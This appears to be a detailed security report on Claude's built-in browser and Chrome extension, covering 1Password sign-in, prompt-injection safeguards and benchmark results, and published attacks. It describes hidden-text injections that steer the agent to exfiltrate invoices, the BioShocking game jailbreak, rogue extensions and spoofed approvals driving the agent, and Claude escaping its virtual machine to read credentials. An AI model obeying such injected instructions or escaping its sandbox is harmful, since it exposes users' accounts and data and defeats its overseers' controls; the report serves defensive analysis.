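Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says the feature is limited to paid plans and requires the Claude desktop app, Claude in Chrome, the 1Password app and the 1Password browser extension. Anthropic doesn't list it among the ways to sign in to the built-in browser, so Claude in Chrome is the better choice for people who want to sign in with 1Password.

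When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for access and can add a short reason. The 1Password app shows the user which saved login it would release. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse. The approval lasts only for that session.

The browser extension then fills in the form. According to 1Password's description of the security model, Claude stops reading the page during this step. 1Password enters the user name, password and any one-time code, submits the form and checks whether the submission worked. If it did, the password is no longer on the page when Claude looks again. If it failed, 1Password empties the fields before Claude can continue. Claude receives the saved login's title, user name and websites, but not the password or the code.

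1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. This helps against phishing. If a link takes Claude to a fake copy of the supplier's portal built to collect passwords, the address won't match and 1Password should leave the form blank.

The 1Password app sends approved logins to the browser extension in encrypted form, without the logins leaving the Mac. The extension keeps them in memory until the task ends or Chrome closes, for nine hours at most. While Claude controls a tab, 1Password hides its usual suggestions on the page so Claude can't click one to use a login the user hasn't approved.

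The 1Password integration supports user names, passwords and one-time codes, but not passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. It also may not work properly on sites that use "Sign in with Google" or a similar button.

The protection also ends once the site accepts the login. Claude then acts inside a signed-in session where only Anthropic's safeguards govern what it does, which 1Password lists among its accepted risks. The site normally leaves a session cookie in the user's Chrome, so Claude may be able to return to the account in a later task without a new approval from 1Password, until the session expires or the user signs out.

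## Prompt injection: the safeguards and how well they test

If a user stays logged in to a site in the built-in browser, Claude can use that login in later tasks, including one that takes it to a malicious page. Anthropic has added several safeguards meant to protect the user's accounts from such a page at different points in an attack.

### How an attack unfolds

Suppose the bookkeeper asks Claude to compare toner prices while the built-in browser is still logged in to the supplier's portal. An attacker runs one of the shops and has added a few lines of white text on a white background to its page. The bookkeeper wouldn't see this text, but Claude receives it along with the prices. In it, the attacker tells Claude to fetch the latest invoices from the portal and enter the details in a form on the shop's page.

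Claude receives both the bookkeeper's request and the shop's page as material to read, and the attack works if Claude mistakes the attacker's lines for part of its task. Claude then opens the portal, which accepts the session cookie and shows the invoices. It copies the details into the shop's form and submits it, giving the attacker the company's orders, and perhaps its bank details, without a password.

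In an ordinary browser, the shop couldn't do this by itself, because the same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading pages from another. Claude can read both sites because many tasks require it, so it can carry information from one to the other.

Security researchers at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated a similar attack on Perplexity's Comet. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), asking Comet to summarise a page containing hidden instructions was enough to make it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email or open a banking portal.

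Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says a successful injection requires that Claude can read content from outside the user's trusted sources and that it can take actions that could harm the user. Comparing prices in a browser with no logins largely removes the second condition, unless Claude also has access to something like a payroll folder or the company's email.

### Where each safeguard can stop it

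Anthropic blocks some categories of high-risk sites. This could stop the attack before Claude loads the page, but the block probably doesn't cover a new shop that looks like any other.

Claude also asks for permission before it acts on a site for the first time. The bookkeeper could refuse permission for an unfamiliar shop, but they have just asked for a price comparison and can't see anything wrong with the page. They have already approved the portal, so Claude might not ask again there. Approving a site is only a rough check on its content, because strangers write the reviews on a trusted shop and many of the emails in a trusted inbox.

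If Claude loads the page, a probe scans the content for likely injections before Claude acts on it. When the probe finds one, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if needed. The hidden lines stay on the page, so the outcome depends on how Claude responds to the warning.

Claude's training should help it ignore the lines even if the probe misses them. In November 2025, Anthropic said that it puts injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. Some of the injections are worded to seem urgent or official. Anthropic collects new attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to improve later models and the deployed safeguards.

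If the attacker's lines still mislead Claude, the action classifier can stop the next step. It compares each action with the user's request, and a toner comparison doesn't require Claude to open the supplier's portal or paste invoices into a shop's form. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. An attack is probably harder to catch when the attacker wants something close to the real task. If the bookkeeper had asked Claude to send the invoices to an accountant, for example, an injection might only need to change the address.

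According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information, even on a site the user has chosen to always allow. In the example, Claude could therefore ask the bookkeeper for approval just before filling in the shop's form. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and following instructions in emails or web content. The last prohibition is the goal of the other safeguards, not a separate protection. The ban on purchases is hard to reconcile with the Cowork safety guide, where Anthropic advises users to approve actions manually when a task involves buying something.

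The classifier doesn't check every use of a connector. If the user has set a connector's tool to "Always allow", Claude can use it under automatic approval without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A malicious page could therefore try to get Claude to send data out through an always-allowed email tool instead of a web form. Users can set such a tool to "Always ask", an option that Anthropic is still rolling out.

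### Automatic and manual approval

Users can choose how much Claude checks with them. The built-in browser uses the conversation's approval mode and has no separate one.

| Mode | What happens before Claude acts | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude asks the user to allow or deny the action | Enterprise plans, except in the extension's side panel |
| Auto | The classifier checks the action and can block it | The extension's side panel, and new conversations on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team as the rollout reaches them |
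| Skip | Claude goes ahead without either check | Nowhere |

Auto is the default for most people who use the built-in browser, or soon will be. Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that Auto would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, though its introductory guide still describes the rollout as under way. Anyone who last chose Manual in the app keeps it. Enterprise customers start in Manual, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The October announcement's wording suggests that new tasks in the desktop app usually started in Manual before then, while the extension's side panel had used Auto since August.

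Safety checks can't cover every action in Skip mode, although Anthropic promises checks on "every action" in its help page for the built-in browser. Probes do run in every mode. It's less clear whether Claude still asks about each new site in Auto mode. Anthropic lists that question among the browser's safeguards but doesn't explain how it fits with a mode designed to avoid interruptions, so users in Auto shouldn't count on seeing it.

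Anthropic has evidence that people are poor at manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

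These results may exaggerate the difference for the built-in browser. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the bookkeeper, and a request to open the wrong website may be easier to recognise than a dangerous command. The classifier also missed about one command in nine. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

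Anthropic still recommends Manual when a task involves sensitive accounts or a new site, or could have effects that are hard to undo. Because the testers' attention faded so quickly, Manual probably works best for short tasks with only a few requests to review.

### Anthropic's tests from 2025 to 2026

Before announcing the extension's pilot in August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. When Claude worked autonomously, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without added safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them.

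In November 2025 Anthropic tested its safeguards with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted only the attacks Claude encountered. Of these, 8.0% succeeded against Opus 4.5, then the new model, without safeguards, 7.6% with the pilot's original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

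By August 2026, no attack in the test Anthropic first developed for the pilot succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in Cowork, even without probes or the classifier. Anthropic therefore replaced that test with stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses. Without added safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With probes and the classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, while 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found all were in low-severity scenarios.

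The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, the attack success rate was 1.4% on the earlier test and 16.7% on the harder one. Anthropic changed its grading and the model's thinking settings between the tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but those changes seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. The probes used at the time reduced the rate on the harder test only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

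The system card for Opus 5, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, gives more detail. Its version of the harder test has 129 environments that Claude never saw in training, with ten attempts in each, or 1,290 in all. Anthropic selected environments in which Claude always sees the attack, through a screenshot or the text of the page. A program checks whether the attack achieved its aim. The results below are for models with extended thinking turned on.

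| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Environments with a success, no added safeguards | Successful attempts in Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks on their own, but hardly at all once the probes and classifier are running. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 depend heavily on those safeguards. This is a good reason to avoid Skip, which removes the classifier.

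A rate of 0% doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 environments were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Attackers will also look for methods that Anthropic didn't test.

Anthropic's safety page for the extension gives an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8. This figure probably comes from the same test, since one success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%, which matches the result in Auto. If so, it is directly comparable with the 0% for Opus 5. But Anthropic attributes the figure to internal testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds more like the automated attacker of November 2025. That test was easier, so its result wouldn't be comparable. In either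 case, the figure includes the safeguards, so it doesn't describe Opus 4.8 alone.

### Newer models and other tests

The Opus 5 card also reports results from an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which measures an attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5 the chance was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For Opus 4.8 it was 0.5% and 5.5%. For Muse Spark, the best model from another company, it was 16.5% within 15 attempts. This benchmark isn't specific to browsers, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table above.

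In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on the same benchmark. When a blocking safeguard intervenes, it can pass a Fable user's request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests. Opus 4.8 on its own resisted browser attacks much less well than Opus 5, so a task that falls back to it relies more on the probes and classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and reported the results in its August article on Claude Code. Trajectory Labs kept 72 attack scenarios secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable review mode. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older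 Claude model, so the Claude models didn't benefit from facing attacks designed for a competitor's model. But the attacks weren't tailored to the newer Claude models, as a determined attacker's might be.

None of these tests was specifically about the built-in browser. Anthropic ran its browser test in Cowork's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, and published the Opus 5 card before the built-in browser came out. The August results appeared in the announcement about Claude in Chrome. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's extension.

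In its launch post, Anthropic says that the built-in browser has the same safeguards as the extension and refers readers to the extension's announcement, which describes them. The extension's test results probably mostly apply to the built-in browser too, because the model, probes and classifier provide most of the protection. They may not apply exactly, because a browser can pass a page to Claude as text, as a screenshot or as both, and Trajectory Labs found that success rates differed between tasks that returned text and tasks that used screenshots. A separate test of the built-in browser would show how closely its results match the extension's.

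### What a small success rate means

Fable 5's rate of 0.3% means that about three in every 1,000 test attacks succeed. If Claude meets 100 attacks, each with a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.997^100, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. At a rate of 0.08%, that chance would be about 8%.

The calculation assumes that every attack reaches Claude, that each has the same chance of succeeding, and that the outcomes are independent. It counts attacks, and most web pages contain none, so a user may have to visit far more than 100 pages before Claude encounters 100 attacks.

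Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Independent attempts would give about a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without added safeguards, with success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Repetition helps the attacker less than independence would predict, probably because some attacks keep failing however often the attacker tries them. The 26% is therefore probably too high for someone who meets many versions of the same attack.

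An attacker who doesn't care which user is harmed has better odds because, as Anthropic points out in the Fable 5.1 card, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.3% success rate, an average of three in a thousand agents would follow its instructions. But the agents may all use the same model and safeguards, so an email that gets past them once could succeed in many inboxes.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than real life in one respect, because the test attackers can keep refining their methods against the scenarios, while a real attacker doesn't know how the user has set up Claude and risks detection with each attempt. But real attackers have more time and can look for weaknesses that the test doesn't cover, so the published rate could be too high or too low.

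### What happens if an injection succeeds

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines what an agent could do after an injection had worked. The two University of Washington computer scientists tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April. They built test pages that embedded content from another site, then checked what each agent could read and do.

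| Product | Reads content embedded from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed text when the test page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in a new mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
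| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four of the seven products had the capabilities needed for one site to steal data from another through the agent: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full attack only on Atlas. Guardrails in the other three products' models blocked a simple injection. The researchers didn't try to write sophisticated injections, so a better one might succeed.

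Claude also had two capabilities that could make a successful attack worse. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, but no other agent, it could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Only Claude could run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside a page, which could let an attacker do almost anything there that the user can. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against Claude for Chrome for this reason.

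The study predates both the built-in browser and the classifier that Anthropic added to the extension in August, so it can't show how well they would stop such an attack. Its description of the underlying risk still applies. Anthropic gives the built-in browser the same browsing capabilities as the extension, but doesn't say on its help page whether they include running JavaScript. The separate profile does reduce what an attacker could reach. Kohlbrenner warned in the University of Washington's news article about agents with access to "a browser that contains your credentials", and the built-in browser starts without any.

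The researchers sent their findings to all the companies at least 60 days before publication. They had useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but Anthropic didn't respond. Microsoft, which makes one of the products, partly funded the study through gifts.

### LayerX's attack on six products

The security company LayerX got an injection to work on Claude's extension and published its findings on 30 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). The attack, which LayerX named BioShocking, presents the agent with a game in which wrong answers win. Once the agent accepts that normal rules don't apply, the game directs it to a site where the user is signed in and has it copy login details. All six agents that LayerX tested copied the details.

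| Product | LayerX reported it to the company | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic's attempted fix failed |

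The login details were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* also noted. LayerX didn't report a success rate or name the Claude model it used. Its test also began with the user asking the agent to play the game, so the page's instructions looked more like part of the task than hidden text would during a price comparison.

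The result is still serious because the fix failed and the attack reached an account unrelated to the page. Anthropic has since trained newer models and added the action classifier, which might detect that solving a puzzle doesn't require opening a private code repository. LayerX's report contains no test of that defence. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading anything in a signed-in account. Anthropic's special confirmations cover downloading files and entering sensitive information, so they may come too late to stop Claude from reading what is in the account.

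In the built-in browser, this attack would work only if the user had signed in to the repository there or imported its login.

### Can the problem be solved?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, doubted that anyone could make such an agent safe. On the day of the pilot, Willison (2025) repeated in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* his expectation that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed". He credited Anthropic with being open about the risks but called an 11.2% attack success rate catastrophic. He found it hard to imagine when releasing such a tool would be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risks.

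Anthropic hasn't answered Willison directly in its posts about these defences, but it has addressed the same question. In November 2025 it wrote that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Its stated aim was for agents to handle high-value tasks without *significant* risk, a lower standard than Willison's. When it took the extension out of beta in August 2026, it still described prompt injection as a moving target.

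The attack success rates that Willison criticised have since fallen a long way, even with stronger attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the 0% result as a sign that the problem might be over, but also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. However, Anthropic's study of permission requests supports Willison's doubts about users. Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a classifier, which does better than people but still makes mistakes.

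The remaining disagreement is about whether a very low failure rate is enough. It probably is for comparing public prices, because a rare successful attack would gain the attacker little. For email or banking, *Building Browser Agents* argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable, because detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any type of attack. Anthropic's advice against using either browser for sensitive information is consistent with this.

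Roesner and Kohlbrenner want stronger limits outside the model. A browser could run a separate agent for each site, track where information came from, restrict where it can go, and reserve certain actions for the user. These limits would hold even if an injection manipulated the model, but they would also interfere with ordinary tasks, such as copying figures from a portal into an online spreadsheet. The built-in browser's separate profile provides some isolation, but Claude can still carry data between the sites the user has signed in to there.

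## Attacks through other software and stolen accounts

A hostile web page has to mislead Claude about its task. An attacker who can pose as the user has an easier job, because Claude treats the attacker's instructions as the task. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. Safeguards that compare Claude's actions with the user's request can detect little when the request itself is malicious.

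Other software on the computer can pose as the user in this way, and so can a thief with access to the user's Claude account.

### Other extensions in the user's Chrome

Suppose the bookkeeper's Chrome has both Claude in Chrome and a coupon-finding extension with permission to change pages on claude.ai, Claude's website. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that an extension like the coupon finder could start tasks in Claude in Chrome because Claude in Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person.

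The other extension couldn't write its own request and had to choose from nine tasks built into Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News (2026) listed them: three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar, three use DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three are practice tasks for new users. In one task, Claude looks for promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. Neither article explains how an attacker would obtain what Claude had read, so the clearest danger is from tasks that change something.

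By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude could read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The choice of Claude model made no difference because the fault was in the extension.

Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May, along with a weakness that attackers couldn't exploit on its own, in how the side panel sets its permission mode. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them. It said it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, a flaw LayerX had found in April, and that a complete fix was still pending. The limit of nine tasks was part of its response to ClaudeBleed. Anthropic didn't treat the side-panel weakness as a vulnerability, because only the extension uses that setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.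 The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and confirmed that both problems were still there. Anthropic hadn't responded publicly by 14 July.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic closed the gap when it rebuilt the side panel in August. If it didn't, the panel's new default, Auto, may have made the problem worse, because the classifier would compare Claude's actions with a task the user never requested, and the actions would match that task.

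Another security company, Forever Security, later took control of Claude in Chrome from a different extension that needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported the finding on 16 September, along with similar attacks on Chrome's Gemini, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. With Claude in Chrome, the researchers could direct the agent but couldn't read local files, take screenshots or copy the browsing history. Forever Security lists a $600 bounty for the Claude finding, compared with $7,000 for Comet, where the extension could also read files. The Claude result is based on the company's own account, and The Hacker News described all five as demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

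The built-in browser avoids this kind of attack because extensions in the user's Chrome don't run there. But choosing it under Preferred browser doesn't remove the risk, because Claude in Chrome stays installed and other extensions may still be able to reach it.

*Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (Arntz, 2026) advised people to remove extensions they don't recognise and to consider disabling Claude's extension on computers that handle sensitive mail or business accounts. In July, disabling Claude's extension meant giving up most browser work in Cowork. Now people can remove it and still use the built-in browser for web tasks.

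### Steering Claude from claude.ai

Even after a user removes Claude in Chrome, other extensions can still change claude.ai, where users can also direct Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, Cowork sessions on claude.ai can use the built-in browser while the desktop app is online. The bookkeeper can therefore have Claude fetch invoices from home through the browser on the office computer. An attacker who controls the bookkeeper's claude.ai page might be able to do the same.

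The closest evidence comes from Dispatch, an older Cowork feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. On 4 November 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security reported that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. In Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, a script on the user's claude.ai page gets Claude Desktop to install a software package, which then opens the Calculator app. An attacker could have used the same access to steal files or install a backdoor.

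Claude asked for approval during the test, but the requests appeared on the web page that the script controlled, so the script could approve them. Claude also hesitated over the unfamiliar package, then went ahead after a reassuring message that seemed to come from the user.

The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives the researchers' account of Anthropic's response. The researchers reported the flaw on 14 May, and Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of one it had already found. On 13 October Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the researchers said attackers could still exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's help page, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it for now.

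Weizman ran the test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. He also described an attack in which a malicious extension on someone's home computer reaches their work laptop because both use the same Claude account, but he didn't demonstrate it. Forever Security has seen personal Claude accounts with this cross-device feature turned on at its customers' workplaces, but knows of no real attacks.

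Weizman also wrote that Cowork sessions let extensions carry out "the very same attack", but he published no test of this and promised a follow-up. The claim seems too broad for most current sessions. In the Dispatch test, the package ran on the user's computer, but a Cowork session in the cloud runs its code on Anthropic's servers, so a package Claude installed there wouldn't give the attacker control of the user's computer.

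The built-in browser, by contrast, runs on the user's computer even when the session is in the cloud. Judging by Anthropic's documentation, an attack through it is plausible. An attacker who controlled the bookkeeper's claude.ai page might ask Claude to open the supplier's portal, where the browser may still be signed in, and read the invoices. No published test has shown that this works.

Anthropic's approval modes may not help much. A user can answer Claude's questions from another device, so in Manual the attacker might be able to approve the actions. In Auto, opening the portal would match the request, so the classifier might not block it. The attacker might still fail if Claude found the request suspicious or the bookkeeper noticed. Anthropic sends a notification to the user's phone when Claude finishes a task or needs input, so one about an unfamiliar task could alert the bookkeeper.

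A separate browser doesn't remove this risk, and it increases the risk for some people. Before August, people who had never installed Claude in Chrome had no browser that Claude could operate from claude.ai. They now have one by default, though it starts out logged in to no accounts.

People who use Claude only in the desktop app can sign out of claude.ai in Chrome, so that Chrome extensions have no claude.ai session to misuse. This is easier with the built-in browser than with Claude in Chrome. Closing the desktop app when it isn't needed also keeps attackers from reaching the built-in browser. Anthropic recommends separate accounts for people who want to keep their work and home use of Claude apart. Separate accounts would also block the route from a home computer to a work laptop.

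### Stolen Claude sessions

An attacker who steals a user's Claude login doesn't need an extension. On 31 August 2026, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warning* that infostealers, malware built to collect saved logins and similar data, were taking signed-in Claude sessions from people's browsers. The attackers used the stolen sessions to get into paid accounts and use up the victims' allowances.

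Someone who steals an account usually doesn't need the password and can work from their own computer, so the victim's Chrome doesn't have to be open. The thief may also find private material in old conversations, including screenshots of pages Claude visited.

The reported harm is the loss of paid usage. A thief could also operate the built-in browser, though this is an inference that Anthropic's guide to using Cowork across devices makes plausible. If the desktop app is open, the thief might start a task on claude.ai and have Claude use whatever accounts are signed in on the victim's computer. A check on that computer the first time a new device tries to use its browser would make this harder, but the guide mentions no such check. The same risk applies to Claude in Chrome, because Cowork sessions on the web can use it too.

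According to the guide, a cloud session can reach folders on the user's computer only if the session started on the desktop or is a scheduled task. The guide describes no similar limit for the browser. The file limit may not stop a thief, because the user can resume a desktop session from the web, and someone with the stolen login could probably do the same.

Malware on the victim's computer might not need Claude, because it could try to copy login cookies directly from either browser. Cookie import adds to this risk by creating a second copy of each chosen login. On Windows, Chrome's extra encryption protects only Chrome's copy, so the second copy depends on whatever protection the Claude app provides. Unexplained use of a Claude plan's limits is worth investigating, but malware that steals only website cookies wouldn't cause it.

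### Cowork's escape from its virtual machine

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Cowork's virtual machine, which then ran on the user's computer, could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings. On 23 July, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI reported that Claude could leave the virtual machine and read and write files across the Mac.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. Claude then used a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system, to reach files far outside that folder without the user seeing a permission request. The exposed files included cloud service credentials and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Accomplish AI estimated that the problem affected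 about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally.

This contradicts Anthropic's description of what the virtual machine could reach, but it doesn't show that Claude could open the Mac's keychain, the encrypted store where Anthropic said Cowork's own credentials stayed. SSH keys and cloud credentials are often stored as ordinary files, and The Next Web's article doesn't mention the keychain.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem, but people who chose to run it locally were still exposed unless they changed their configuration. On 6 October Anthropic removed the local option for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. Their new tasks now run in the cloud, but tasks already started on their own computers stay there until they finish.

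Anthropic gave other reasons for the move. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Rieseberg says that users disliked how much disk space and battery power the virtual machine needed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Anthropic's help pages still describe both local and cloud sessions. Organisations that use local sessions should check whether their version is still vulnerable.

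Accomplish AI showed that Claude could escape the virtual machine after a message from its own user. The researchers published their finding a month before Cowork had its own browser. TNW's report on the browser's launch cited the escape as evidence that the risk of prompt injection was real, although the research did not demonstrate prompt injection. Prompt injection could make such a flaw more dangerous by letting an outsider trigger it.

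The virtual machine never isolated the user's browser. Anthropic says that in local sessions, only shell commands and the code Claude writes run inside it. Now that the machine is in the cloud, a similar escape would no longer lead directly to the user's files, but the built-in browser and its logins are still on the user's computer. In a local session, an escape like the one on the Mac could perhaps expose the files where either browser stores its logins. This is also an inference, because Accomplish AI's reported results don't include browser logins.

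On Windows, the security company Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's virtual machine and turned off its network restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Anthropic replied in March that this didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That argument is fairly convincing for the browser, since such an attacker could try to steal its logins directly. But Armadin pointed out that security software has trouble monitoring what happens inside a virtual machine, so an attacker could use one to hide.

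An attacker can also steal files without escaping a sandbox. Anthropic's May article describes a malicious file in a user's Cowork folder whose hidden instructions made Claude upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting uploads that didn't use the session's own credentials. Invoices from a supplier's portal also come from outside and could contain hidden instructions, whichever browser Claude uses to download them.

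### Flaws in the built-in browser itself

As of early December 2026, security researchers don't appear to have published a flaw specific to the built-in browser. The closest thing to one is that, in some company deployments, the browser used to offer a client certificate to any site that requested one. Anthropic has since changed this.

This is only weak evidence that the browser is safe, since it is little more than three months old. LayerX found ClaudeBleed eight months after Anthropic announced the extension's pilot. The built-in browser also needs its own security updates, and updating Chrome doesn't update the Claude app.

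### Risks by browser

The table compares someone who uses only the built-in browser, with Claude in Chrome removed, with someone who uses only Claude in Chrome.

| Risk | Built-in browser | Claude in Chrome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a web page | Can reach accounts signed in there | Can reach accounts signed in to the user's Chrome profile | Tests on the extension; none specific to the built-in browser |
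| Another Chrome extension controls Claude's extension | Avoided | Exposed | Manifold and Forever Security demonstrated attacks |
| An extension directs Claude through claude.ai | Probably exposed while the desktop app is online | Probably exposed while Cowork can reach Chrome | Weizman demonstrated it for Dispatch, not for either browser |
| A thief uses a stolen Claude session | Probably exposed while the desktop app is online | Probably exposed while Cowork can reach Chrome | Abdullahi reported stolen sessions and lost allowances; use of the browser is inferred |
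| Malware copies website logins from the computer | Exposed; cookie import adds a second copy | Exposed, with extra encryption in Chrome on Windows | Inferred for the built-in browser |
| Claude escapes a local virtual machine | Stored logins might be exposed | Stored logins might be exposed | Accomplish AI reached files on a Mac; access to browser logins is inferred |
| Hidden instructions in a downloaded file | Exposed | Exposed | Anthropic described one case and fixed that route |

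## Managing the browser in an organisation

On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can reduce several of these risks for everyone at once. The owner decides which browsers Claude may use, whether staff may copy logins into the built-in browser, which sites Claude may open, and what to tell staff. Both browsers and cookie import are now on by default in most organisations, so they stay on unless the owner turns them off.

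### Which browsers to allow

An owner can allow the built-in browser, the Claude in Chrome extension, both or neither. The switch for the built-in browser is under Organization settings > Capabilities, and the extension's settings are under Organization settings > Claude in Chrome. The built-in browser's switch was under Organization settings > Cowork until at least October, and some of Anthropic's help pages still give that location. The defaults below come from Anthropic's current guide for administrators. HIPAA is the US health-privacy law.

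| | Team | Enterprise | Enterprise with HIPAA enabled | Enterprise with the HIPAA configuration for local Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in browser | On | On unless an owner has turned it off | Off until an owner turns it on | Unavailable |
| Cookie import | On | On | Off until an owner turns it on | Unavailable |
| Claude in Chrome | On | On unless an owner has turned it off | Off until an owner turns it on | Off until an owner turns it on |

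If staff mostly hand over separate web tasks, the built-in browser alone is probably enough. Turning off the extension keeps Claude out of their own Chrome, so a task can't move there when the built-in browser is offline. A sales team that works in a CRM all day may still need the extension.

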